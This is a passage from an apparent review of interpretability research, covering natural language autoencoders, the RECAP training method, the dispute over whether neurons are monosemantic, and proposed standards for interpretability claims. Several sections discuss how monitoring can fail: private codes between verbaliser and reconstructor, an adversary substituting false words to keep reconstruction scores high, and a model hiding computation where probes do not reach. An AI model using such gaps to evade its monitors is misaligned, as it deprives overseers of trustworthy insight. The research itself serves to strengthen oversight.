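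Šekrst and Geld base their case against reconstruction scores on this difference. They imagine an explanation that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part helps the reconstructor find the activation. An auditor wants to know the second part, but the reconstructor may not need it. If someone replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

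They compare this with an earlier experiment at Anthropic, in which Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers thought that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". When they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed in this way. A reconstruction score provides no comparable check on an explanation of what an activation does.

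An obvious reply is that words about purpose can matter to the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation and used the reconstructor to alter the activation accordingly, the model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they think it shows only that the words lead the reconstructor to produce a different activation. The intervention had to test whether the original activation played the role that the words gave it, and the result fits several interpretations. The state could have been a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards even numbers.

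### One false claim at a time

Denamganaï measured how well reconstruction distinguishes a true explanation from a nearly identical false one. The test used conversations between people and chatbots, and a natural language autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A separate language model changed one claim in each explanation and left almost everything else alone. For example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in an explanation that made eight other claims. The altered version counted as false if the new content appeared nowhere in the conversation.

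The reconstructor then acted as a stand-in for a human monitor. It turned each version of the explanation into an activation, and the version that came closer to the real activation *h* won:

score of explanation c = cos(R(c), h)

This should favour the tool, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser and the scoring uses the real activation, which a person reading an explanation never has. The original explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternatives differed from it in a single claim, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is consistent with guessing.

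Denamganaï attributes the difference to training. An autoencoder is trained only to write explanations from which its own activation can be reconstructed, not to rule out competing explanations. The reconstruction errors support this. Changing one claim increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while using an explanation of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, so new wording affected the reconstruction more than a new false claim did.

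The 60.2% is hard to interpret, however, because the experiment assumes that the original explanation was true. In the natural language autoencoder for Opus 4.6, only 28% of claims about named people or things were true. If the claims altered in this experiment were equally unreliable, most comparisons would have been between two false explanations. Even a perfect judge would then be expected to choose the original in only 64% of comparisons: the 28% where it was true, and half of the remaining 72% by guessing. The low figure may therefore reflect errors by the verbaliser as well as the reconstructor's insensitivity. It also comes from a draft that tested one autoencoder on at most 40 conversations, and a person could have checked every altered claim by reading the conversation.

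Dingeto tested individual claims in a similar way, on ordinary web text. Explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and counted the claim as grounded if the score fell by more than a set amount. With a threshold of 0.05, a drop from 0.84 to 0.83 would not count. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims were grounded. This is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes were also about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject of the text, which suggests that the activation lacked many of the details.

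Both studies used an autoencoder for the same Qwen model, so they aren't two independent cases. They give conflicting evidence about a private code. In Denamganaï's test, a rewording by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as an explanation of another conversation would have. This makes a code based on word choice unlikely, although about one rewording in twenty moved the reconstruction much further, and those rewordings couldn't be identified from the text.

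The private codes that Dingeto found arose in small models trained on artificial stories, where the content of every activation is known exactly. Dingeto tested the codes with a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's output. In the coded parts of the explanations, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the new one. True claims remained useful to the new reconstructor, so the drop wasn't simply due to a weaker reconstructor. Replacing the reconstructor could expose a code that survives paraphrasing.

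### Changing the target model instead

Dingeto first tried to improve the verbaliser by rewarding it for grounded claims. The verbaliser's score rose because it structured its sentences differently, but an independent check found no more grounded claims than before. The next idea was to train the target model instead, so that selected information would always be easy to read from its activations.

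The method, RECAP, adds a set of simple predictors to the target during its training. Each one looks at an activation and has to answer a question with a known answer, such as whether the last stretch of text contained the word "harbour". The target then learns from two losses at once:

L = L(next token) + w × L(predictors)

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and *w* sets how much the second term counts. If the activation doesn't show whether "harbour" occurred, the second term is large, and training changes the target's weights until the activation shows this. An auditor then trains a new probe on the activations to check the verbaliser's claims, rather than reusing the original predictors, which might have developed a private code with the target.

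This precaution was necessary. In an early version with 512 words, the predictors achieved a low loss even though a new probe could read nothing from the activations, because each word was so rare that answering "absent" every time was nearly always right. Dingeto fixed this by giving the rare cases more weight.

In the artificial stories, new verbalisers then stated the selected information correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. New probes could tell whether a selected word had occurred with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a version without RECAP. But when a new verbaliser claimed that a word was in the text, it was right only 44% of the time, up from 6% without RECAP. That is still too low to rely on, and the verbaliser also missed most of the selected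 words that were there.

Checking the verbaliser's claims with a probe worked much better than trusting them. The probe caught 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the scoring penalty that a false word would normally bring. The probe still separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.95, whereas the AUROC of a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance.

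The target became worse at predicting the next token as more words were selected. With 64 words, its next-token loss rose by 0.010 nats, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 1%. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats and that probability fell by 13% to 18%, which no developer of a commercial model would accept. A few hundred steps of further training without the predictors also began to erase the effect, so developers would have to keep the predictors in place or restore them regularly.

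RECAP can verify a single claim without relying on the verbaliser, which no reconstruction score can do. But somebody has to select the information in advance and supply the right answers. For words that were not selected, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. It is easy to label whether a text contains "harbour", but it is also easy to check by reading the text. Nobody has correct labels for "the model intends to deceive the user". Dingeto also points out that a model can store information without using it. Replacing the activations that held the selected words barely changed Pythia's behaviour, and a model could in principle do its important computation somewhere the predictors don't cover.

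### Verbalisers as a source of leads

Anthropic's advice to treat explanations as hypotheses also defends verbalisers against several of the objections. False details do limited harm if someone checks them before acting. It also matters less that accurate reconstruction doesn't establish that an explanation is true, because a separate experiment tests the hypothesis. For example, the researchers who looked into Claude's Russian answers confirmed their suspicion in the training data rather than with a reconstruction score.

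The defence doesn't cover text inversion, though, because a verbaliser that only restates the transcript will produce no better leads than a person reading the transcript. Denamganaï makes the general point that giving a monitor the activations as well as the transcript can improve its performance only on questions the transcript leaves open. The experiment with secret words therefore matters more to the defence than any reconstruction score, because in it a verbaliser produced a lead that was not in the text.

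False leads also take time to follow, and there may be many of them. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations, one for each token of their transcripts, and used a judge model to identify which were about the threat an auditor was looking for. On three of their four datasets, between 1.3% and 30% of the explanations were. They found that an auditor didn't need to read them all. A simple program ranked tokens by their place in the chat, such as the user's message or the start of the reply. Explaining only the top 5% was on average 95.8% as likely to produce at least one relevant explanation as explaining every token.

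For a 1,000-token transcript, this would leave 50 explanations of about 130 tokens each, which a person can read in half an hour. But the program learned to rank explanations from examples in which the judge had already marked the relevant ones, and an auditor looking for something unforeseen would have no such examples. Each dataset also put the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. The judge decided only whether an explanation was about the threat, not whether it was true.

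Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection: the advice to test hypotheses works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check an explanation of a rhyme or a faulty translation in several ways. They have no known answer against which to check a hypothesis about hidden aims in a commercial model, so it could remain a hypothesis indefinitely. Šekrst and Geld also worry about explanations that reveal nothing suspicious, because a regulator who believes that the tool reads a model's thoughts may take them as proof that nothing is wrong. A tool that only suggests what to investigate can't support that conclusion, even if its suggestions are good.

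They suggest a partial remedy that uses the reconstructor. An auditor would edit the part of an explanation about what an activation is for, then alter the target's activation to match, as Anthropic's researchers did with "rabbit" and "mouse". If the edit doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does, the auditor should be able to use the claim to predict how the target's behaviour will change. This would be practical for a sample of claims. It would still leave some doubt about claims such as "the model believes it is being tested", since altering an activation that only represented exam-like wording might have the same effect.

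Another approach is to create the internal state on purpose, so that the right answer is known. Denamganaï proposes changing a model's activations to give it a different persona while leaving the transcript unchanged, then testing whether a monitor can pick the correct description of the model from several options. Anyone who had only the transcript would have to guess. Researchers would first have to confirm, without the verbaliser, that the change had produced the intended persona, for instance by having people or a judge model read what the altered model writes next.

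## The dispute over how many neurons have one meaning

Sparse autoencoders and verbalisers both put a second trained model between the researcher and the model being studied. Researchers accepted this because the studied model's own neurons seemed too muddled to read. Nick Cammarata had helped spread that view, but in October 2026 argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mistaken. Most neurons have one main job, Cammarata argued, so people can study a network directly. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and earlier started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons.

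An OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that most of the excitement came from OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers called the work "fine". Cammarata himself describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

### From cats and cars to a V shape

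Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated jobs. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons has to represent several concepts with the same neuron. On this view, the pairings are accidental. A neuron that responds to cats and cars could just as well have responded to cats and teapots, so a list of what activates it reveals very little. Neurons in language models also looked hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers graded the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median grade was 0, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about what the neuron did.

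The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in Inception v1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. Cammarata and his colleagues presented it in 2020 as a neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata looked at it again and saw in about five seconds that the pictures share a V shape. The corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

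The pool table and the train are better evidence for the "V shape" label than the cats, since "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect either. They are stronger evidence if someone used the label to predict them than if someone found them among the pictures that most activate the neuron and then looked for a common theme. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. New photographs of cats posed so that no V is visible, and of V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars, would help decide between the labels. If the neuron fired on 80 of 100 such cats but only 15 of 100 such objects, "cats and cars" would be the more accurate label, even if the V shape explained how the two came to share a neuron.

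Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other developers had since introduced for unrelated reasons. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered coarser concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were right, the small networks should have packed more unrelated things together instead.

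This is stronger evidence than the V shape because the two theories predict different results. But someone still had to decide that a small network's neurons were coarse rather than mixed, and every percentage in the essay depends on the same decision.

### What the percentages count

thezvi, who admires the work, warns against reading the essay's figures as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because the comparison isn't like-for-like. The figures come from different networks, count different things and were used to answer different questions.

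| Figure | Network | What was counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL (2023) | Neurons | Interpretable by the OpenAI project's most generous measure |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL (2026) | 500 neurons chosen at random | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B (2026) | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The two GPT-2 figures do concern the same network, but they measure different things. In 2023, OpenAI graded GPT-4's labels by how well they predicted each neuron's activation. Hindustan Times reports Cammarata's estimate, made with the help of modern AI tools, that 70% of the neurons have just one main meaning. A neuron with one meaning could easily have failed the 2023 test because GPT-4 wrote a poor label for it.

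Chance in the choice of neurons hardly matters. For 70% of a random sample of 500, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the same judge examining all 307,200 neurons would probably pass between 66% and 74% of them. A different judge could change the figure much more. About 350 of the 500 neurons passed, and a slightly stricter judge who rejected one in five of those would pass only 280, or 56%. Examining more neurons would not settle which judge was right.

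The 90% figure needs more explanation because its unit is unfamiliar. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains. GPT-2's neurons barely go below zero, so the distinction hardly matters there. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, roughly

a = gate × up

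The gate is mostly zero or positive, but the "up" value can have either sign. With a gate of 2, an "up" value of 3 gives an activation of 6, and a value of −3 gives −6. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, *w*, and adds the result to the numbers that later layers read. It therefore adds 6*w* in one case and −6*w* in the other. These additions push the model in opposite directions and may occur in quite different texts.

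Labelling the two poles separately is sensible, but it gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated meaning when negative counts as two successes. If 10% of poles fail, between 80% and 90% of neurons have no failing pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron fail.

Of the remaining poles in the Qwen audit, about 7% had two related jobs, and the researchers did not yet understand 2% to 4%. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he examined some small sets more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That standard is easier to meet than having one main job, since a neuron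 with two related jobs would meet it.

People and software seem to have judged the neurons together. Cammarata mentions a tool that assigned unrelated jobs to the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the text before each word, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. He writes that closer inspection of such "unrelated jobs" almost always finds a similar explanation. These rechecks are valuable, but he describes them only for neurons that seemed to have several meanings. If reviewers recheck only those neurons, the share judged to have one meaning can rise but not fall.

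### Labels broad enough to fit anything

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The looseness is clearest in what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, his explanation for most of the mixtures that remain. He says a neuron gains new meanings during training that branch off from its existing ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He would describe a neuron like this as having a few meanings, grouped together because the network treats them as similar.

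This seems fair for "diy". But each step in the chain is short, and the definition doesn't limit the number of steps. If each concept had 50 close relatives and none were shared, three steps would lead to 50³ = 125,000 concepts, more than most people have words for. Real concepts share many relatives, so the true number would be smaller, but a determined reader could still connect most pairs of concepts.

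Language models are very good at this kind of connecting, which is a problem if they help decide what counts as one job. Suppose a fraction *m* of neurons are arbitrary mixtures, and the judge nevertheless finds a unifying label for a fraction *f* of those. If it also passes every neuron that isn't a mixture, the share that passes is

1 − m(1 − f)

A judge would pass 90% of neurons if 10% were mixtures and it was never fooled (f = 0), or if half were mixtures and it was fooled by 80% of them (f = 0.8). The 90% figure therefore can't show how many neurons have one meaning until someone measures *f*. Researchers could do this easily by shuffling together the strongest excerpts for two randomly chosen neurons, presenting them as if they came from one, and counting how often the judge reports a single main job. This would give the judge's results a baseline, as Heap and colleagues' untrained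 networks did for label scores.

Cammarata has a good answer for some individual neurons. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he describes one in a frontier language model that mostly fired on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses he found "pr" words, and the Bengali also fit. Anyone can repeat the decoding. They can also test whether the neuron fires on other "pr" words encoded in Base64, as the label implies, and the label could fail that test.

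Another of his neurons fires on righteous satisfaction when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. The label sounds fanciful, but a person could easily test it by writing twenty sentences that fit it, twenty about ordinary bargains and twenty about expensive purchases that were worth the money. The label "shopping" would fit the neuron's strongest excerpts equally well, but it wrongly predicts that the neuron will fire on all sixty sentences. Oikarinen and colleagues' label "animal" for a neuron that fires on pets is also too broad, and only inputs outside the original excerpts can reveal this kind of error.

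A similar test could check recursive generalization itself, which is a claim about what happens during training. Developers often save copies of a model as it learns. A judge could read the label of a neuron in an early copy, then choose which of ten later offshoots came from that neuron, with the other nine taken from other neurons. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The judge should do little better than that if pairings are arbitrary, and much better if Cammarata is right. He says the pattern has held everywhere he has watched neurons grow, but he knew what each neuron had become, and the judge would not.

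### The companion paper and outside studies

On 10 November, Goodfire published the promised technical paper, with Cammarata among its authors. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. AI agents write the descriptions, and the researchers test them in four ways. The first two, detection and simulation, share their names with the older tests of labels. The third, mode classification, concerns a neuron's modes, which are groups of the small circuits that activate it. A neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several, and the researchers' example is a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for "tornado". The number of modes is a more definite criterion than "one main job" because it depends on how the network computes the activation as well as on whether a reader sees a connection. The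 fourth test, input synthesis, uses newly created text and is the closest to the experiment with sixty sentences.

The paper also compares neurons with random directions. Nothing in training would give a randomly chosen direction a single meaning. If agents described such directions as neatly as they describe neurons, the neatness would have to come from the agents or the text.

Sparsity matters to the dispute because it helps decide whether a neuron's label can ignore weak activations. As inneratom-ai recounts, Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer, set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 8%, raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.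 They did not change one further expert that is always in use. The weak activations still contribute something, since a 2.9% rise from a hypothetical loss of 2 nats would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

That result comes from a single model. inneratom-ai applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models and found that many need a much larger share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more. Even at 320 neurons per layer, someone checking explanations by reading labels would have to read 12,800 of them for one token in a model with 40 layers.

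In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, partly support Cammarata by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks mixed if judged by the texts that activate it, but it adds the same name in both cases. The label it got from Choi and colleagues' automatic method doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

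This makes polysemanticity look less arbitrary, but the neuron's activation is no easier to use as a warning sign. Someone monitoring the "John" neuron to catch hackers would also flag Bible students. The 1% is a share of cases, so it can't confirm a figure of 90% for poles. inneratom-ai tested only sparsity, so neither study replicates the Qwen audit.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their labels, the passages that activate them most and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons with misleading labels would have been poor choices, so this is some evidence that the labels are accurate on new text, though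 they were only part of what guided the choice.

### Understanding neurons and understanding networks

Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. This objection would hold even if every label were correct. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a label for each neuron doesn't explain what any pair does together.

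Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since someone can know the main function of most neurons and still be unable to explain how the model produced a particular answer. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

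Cammarata expects the size of networks to help. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which every correct piece limits what its neighbours can be. He thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out one concept such as deception. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that suggestion highly speculative.

The crossword comparison works only if the clues are independent. Each answer in a crossword has its own clue as well as letters from the words that cross it. If an agent reads the labels of neighbouring neurons before it labels the next one, an early mistake can spread and leave the finished map consistent but wrong. Researchers could check for this by hiding one neuron's label and the texts that activate it, then asking an agent to predict which new texts will activate that neuron, based on the neurons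 that feed into it.

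## Proposed criteria and checklists for interpretability claims

Cammarata and Nanda disagreed about whether the same neurons had one meaning, partly because the field has no agreed rule for how broad a meaning may be. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed standards for interpretability claims in general. Most concern whether an explanation is true of the model, and only a few require that people be able to follow it.

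### Three scientific standards

Two models can have the same benchmark score even though one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a shortcut. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could distinguish such models if its claims met three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if rerunning the method finds the same mechanism and the finding still holds when the inputs change. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do under untested conditions.

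The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the translation masculine. The model is biased if that neuron detects doctors, but is only applying grammar if the neuron detects men. On text like the training data, both explanations always predict correctly when the neuron fires. They differ on a female doctor, where only the first predicts that the neuron will fire, and on a male nurse, where only the second does.

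Lee and colleagues say that both explanations are reproducible and can be told apart only by their predictions. But they also say a reproducible explanation should hold on inputs unlike the training data, which would already rule one of them out. This leaves the boundary between the two standards unclear, though the same experiment is useful either way.

They also rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
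|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models come closest on falsifiability because they must make decisions through concepts labelled by experts. In one study of knee X-rays, the model's performance improved when experts corrected the concepts. However, concepts chosen for one task seldom transfer to another. Attention maps, which show the words a model attends to, may suggest ideas but often don't produce a testable claim. Lee and colleagues criticize sparse autoencoders, citing a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat data but that failed to carry over to web text.

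These judgements apply to whole families, and an individual claim can do better or worse than its family. Heap and colleagues labelled one feature of an untrained network "vegetables". The label is easy to falsify and predicts the feature's activity on new text. If a second autoencoder found the same feature, the label might meet all three standards without describing anything the network had learned.

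### Virtues from the philosophy of science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask which of two competing explanations researchers should prefer. They consider an explanation only if it is about the model itself, refers to real things inside it, traces a chain of causes without gaps, and is falsifiable. They then compare the qualifying explanations by their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

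The virtues come from four philosophical accounts of explanation. The Bayesian virtues include accuracy, which is how probable the explanation makes the data, and precision, which is how narrow its predictions are. Another is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation *E* connects separate observations:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

If an explanation assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two observations and a probability of 0.4 to both occurring together, its co-explanation is log(0.4/(0.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.47. Two unrelated neuron labels would score zero because neither affects what the other predicts.

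From Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that wasn't available when someone devised the explanation. From Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim they take the appeal to general laws. From the physicist David Deutsch they take the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve this total:

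log P(data | E) − complexity of E

GPT-4 gave the label "days of the week" to a neuron that mostly fired on days after the word "on". Suppose the label takes 20 bits to state and the data's log probability is −60 bits. Subtracting the label's length gives a score of −80. Adding "and Google" might lengthen the label by 12 bits and improve the fit by only 3, which lowers the score to −89. Adding "after 'on'" might lengthen it by 6 bits and improve the fit by 25, which raises the score to −61. The original label therefore fails the test because it was easy to improve.

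Simplicity also depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose one sparse autoencoder explains an activation with 10 features from a set of a million, and another uses 15 features from a set of a thousand. The first explanation uses fewer features. But identifying one feature in a million takes about 20 bits, and one in a thousand takes about 10, so the first explanation needs about 200 bits and the second about 150. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer measuring bits to counting features. They report that this change stopped autoencoders from needlessly splitting features into narrower ones.

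They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. They rate methods on each virtue using a three-level rubric. For example, a method gets the top mark for simplicity if it rewards short descriptions, the middle mark if it only counts parts, and the lowest if it ignores simplicity. They criticise circuit research for explaining each task separately without general laws. They also suspect that some autoencoder features could change without affecting the model's output much, which would make explanations based on them easy to vary. They are most hopeful about turning explanations into mathematical proofs of how well a model performs.

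The virtues are harder to measure than the formulas suggest. The formulas require probabilities, but Huang and colleagues found that it is often unclear what an English label predicts. For most current labels, researchers would therefore need a judge to decide.

### Measuring whether people understand

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes five dimensions for evaluating interpretability methods. Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified parts explain. Stability is whether the results hold when the random seed or settings change, or when the input is paraphrased. Causal validity is whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. The fifth is human interpretability.

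The survey suggests measuring how much an explanation improves people's predictions of the model's output. It also suggests giving people examples of the model's errors and comparing how many they can fix with and without the explanation. In another test, people look for the cause of an error, and researchers record their accuracy and how long they take.

To check whether an explanation means the same thing to different readers, the survey recommends Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

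κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people read a label and decide whether it fits each of 100 excerpts. They agree on 80, and each says "yes" half the time. They would agree on 50 by chance, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each says "yes" 90% of the time, they would agree on 82 by chance, and the same 80 agreements give a κ of about −0.1. A label like "words related to food" could easily lead to the second case.

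The survey acknowledges that such studies are expensive. If an explanation raises correct predictions from 60% to 70%, each group needs about 180 independent predictions for the difference to be twice its standard error. Collecting that many is practical for one important explanation but not for each of a million labels. The results also depend on the participants' expertise, since an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher and obscure to a doctor, or the reverse.

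Researchers could also claim to have covered the human interpretability dimension without testing anyone. For circuits, the survey lists written descriptions and the trade-off between a circuit's size and how much it explains as priorities under this dimension, and neither requires a human reader. For autoencoder features, it recommends checking whether descriptions are consistent across annotators, who may be models or people.

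### Shared reviewing and graded claims

A standard has little effect if nobody checks whether papers meet it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers could keep reviewing a claim after publication. They could post failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments, which now often get lost in chat servers and forum threads. For example, someone retested the indirect-object circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but reported this in a comment under a blog post.

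The platform would also have pages where researchers debate guidelines, with links to the experiments that support or undermine them. Reviewers could build a public record of their work, which might motivate them to review. The platform does not exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on active users, whom they have not yet recruited.

Each claim would link to the specific plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the platform would lower its estimate of the claim and alert anyone following it. Lan and colleagues suggest calculating the estimates with probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In this logic, two statements with values *a* and *b* are jointly true to the degree

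max(0, a + b − 1)

If a claim needs two assumptions with values of 0.9 and 0.8, together they support it to a degree of 0.7. If a failed replication lowers the second value to 0.2, the support falls to 0.1.

The main example of a graded claim is that a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. The system would estimate a minimality score from the circuit's cost and the performance lost when researchers remove each connection. It would then convert the score into a grade from A to E, with cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60. A grade is more informative than "minimal" or "not minimal", but it depends on rules and measurements that people still have to check.

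Suppose auditors are checking a medical study. Its researchers claim to have found the components that a model uses to label patients as urgent, because restoring those components raises the probability of "urgent". The auditors reproduce the result but reject the study, even though its other methods were sound, because nobody compared "urgent" with "not urgent". If the two labels start with probabilities of 0.2 each, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, restoring a component might raise both to 0.4. The probability of "urgent" would double, but the model would be no closer to choosing it over "not urgent". The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities would be zero before and after, so on this measure the component would have no effect on the decision.

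### The checklist on an invented circuit

Lan and colleagues also provide a ten-item checklist for claims about minimal circuits. Suppose a short report claims that three of a model's 144 attention heads form the minimal circuit for closing brackets. With every other head fixed at its average activation, the model closes 92 of 100 brackets correctly, compared with 96 normally. Removing any one of the three from this reduced model lowers that number to 40 or fewer. Its researchers found the circuit by repeatedly removing whichever head mattered least.

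| Item | Evidence in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of a minimal or sparse circuit | Stated | Pass |
| Sufficiency | 92 correct with only these three heads | Pass |
| Necessity | Large drop without any one of them | Pass |
| Small size | 3 of 144 heads | Pass |
| Causal validation | Interventions on the heads | Pass |
| Robustness on new or changed data | None | Fail |
| Examples not cherry-picked | None | Fail |
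| Comparison with a null baseline | None | Fail |
| Several random seeds | None | Fail |
| Ties explored during pruning | None | Fail |

Giving the claim a pass for necessity is generous, because the researchers removed each head from a model whose other heads they had already disabled. In the full model, another head might do the removed head's work, and Lan and colleagues warn elsewhere about this kind of redundancy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, so a claim that a circuit is all three deserves some suspicion.

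The item about ties guards against the problem that Meloux and colleagues illustrate with components A and B. If two heads perform the same function, the procedure arbitrarily drops one, and the other then looks essential.

The report could pass all ten items without explaining what any of the three heads does, which would leave a reader knowing which part of the model closes brackets but not how the model does it.

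### A language model as the auditor

Lan and colleagues automated the checklist with a prompt that instructs a language model to pass an item only if the explanation contains clear evidence for it. In their one demonstration, a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit passed eight items and failed those on random seeds and ties. They did not report how often the tool makes mistakes.

The model's judgement here is much easier to check than a verbaliser's output, so people who couldn't check the explanation themselves don't simply have to trust the model instead. For example, anyone who can read a report can check whether it mentions a second random seed. If the model also had to quote the sentence it relied on, a person could check most passes in under a minute. Checking a fail would take longer, because the person would have to search the whole report, but a wrong fail would do less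 harm than a wrong pass.

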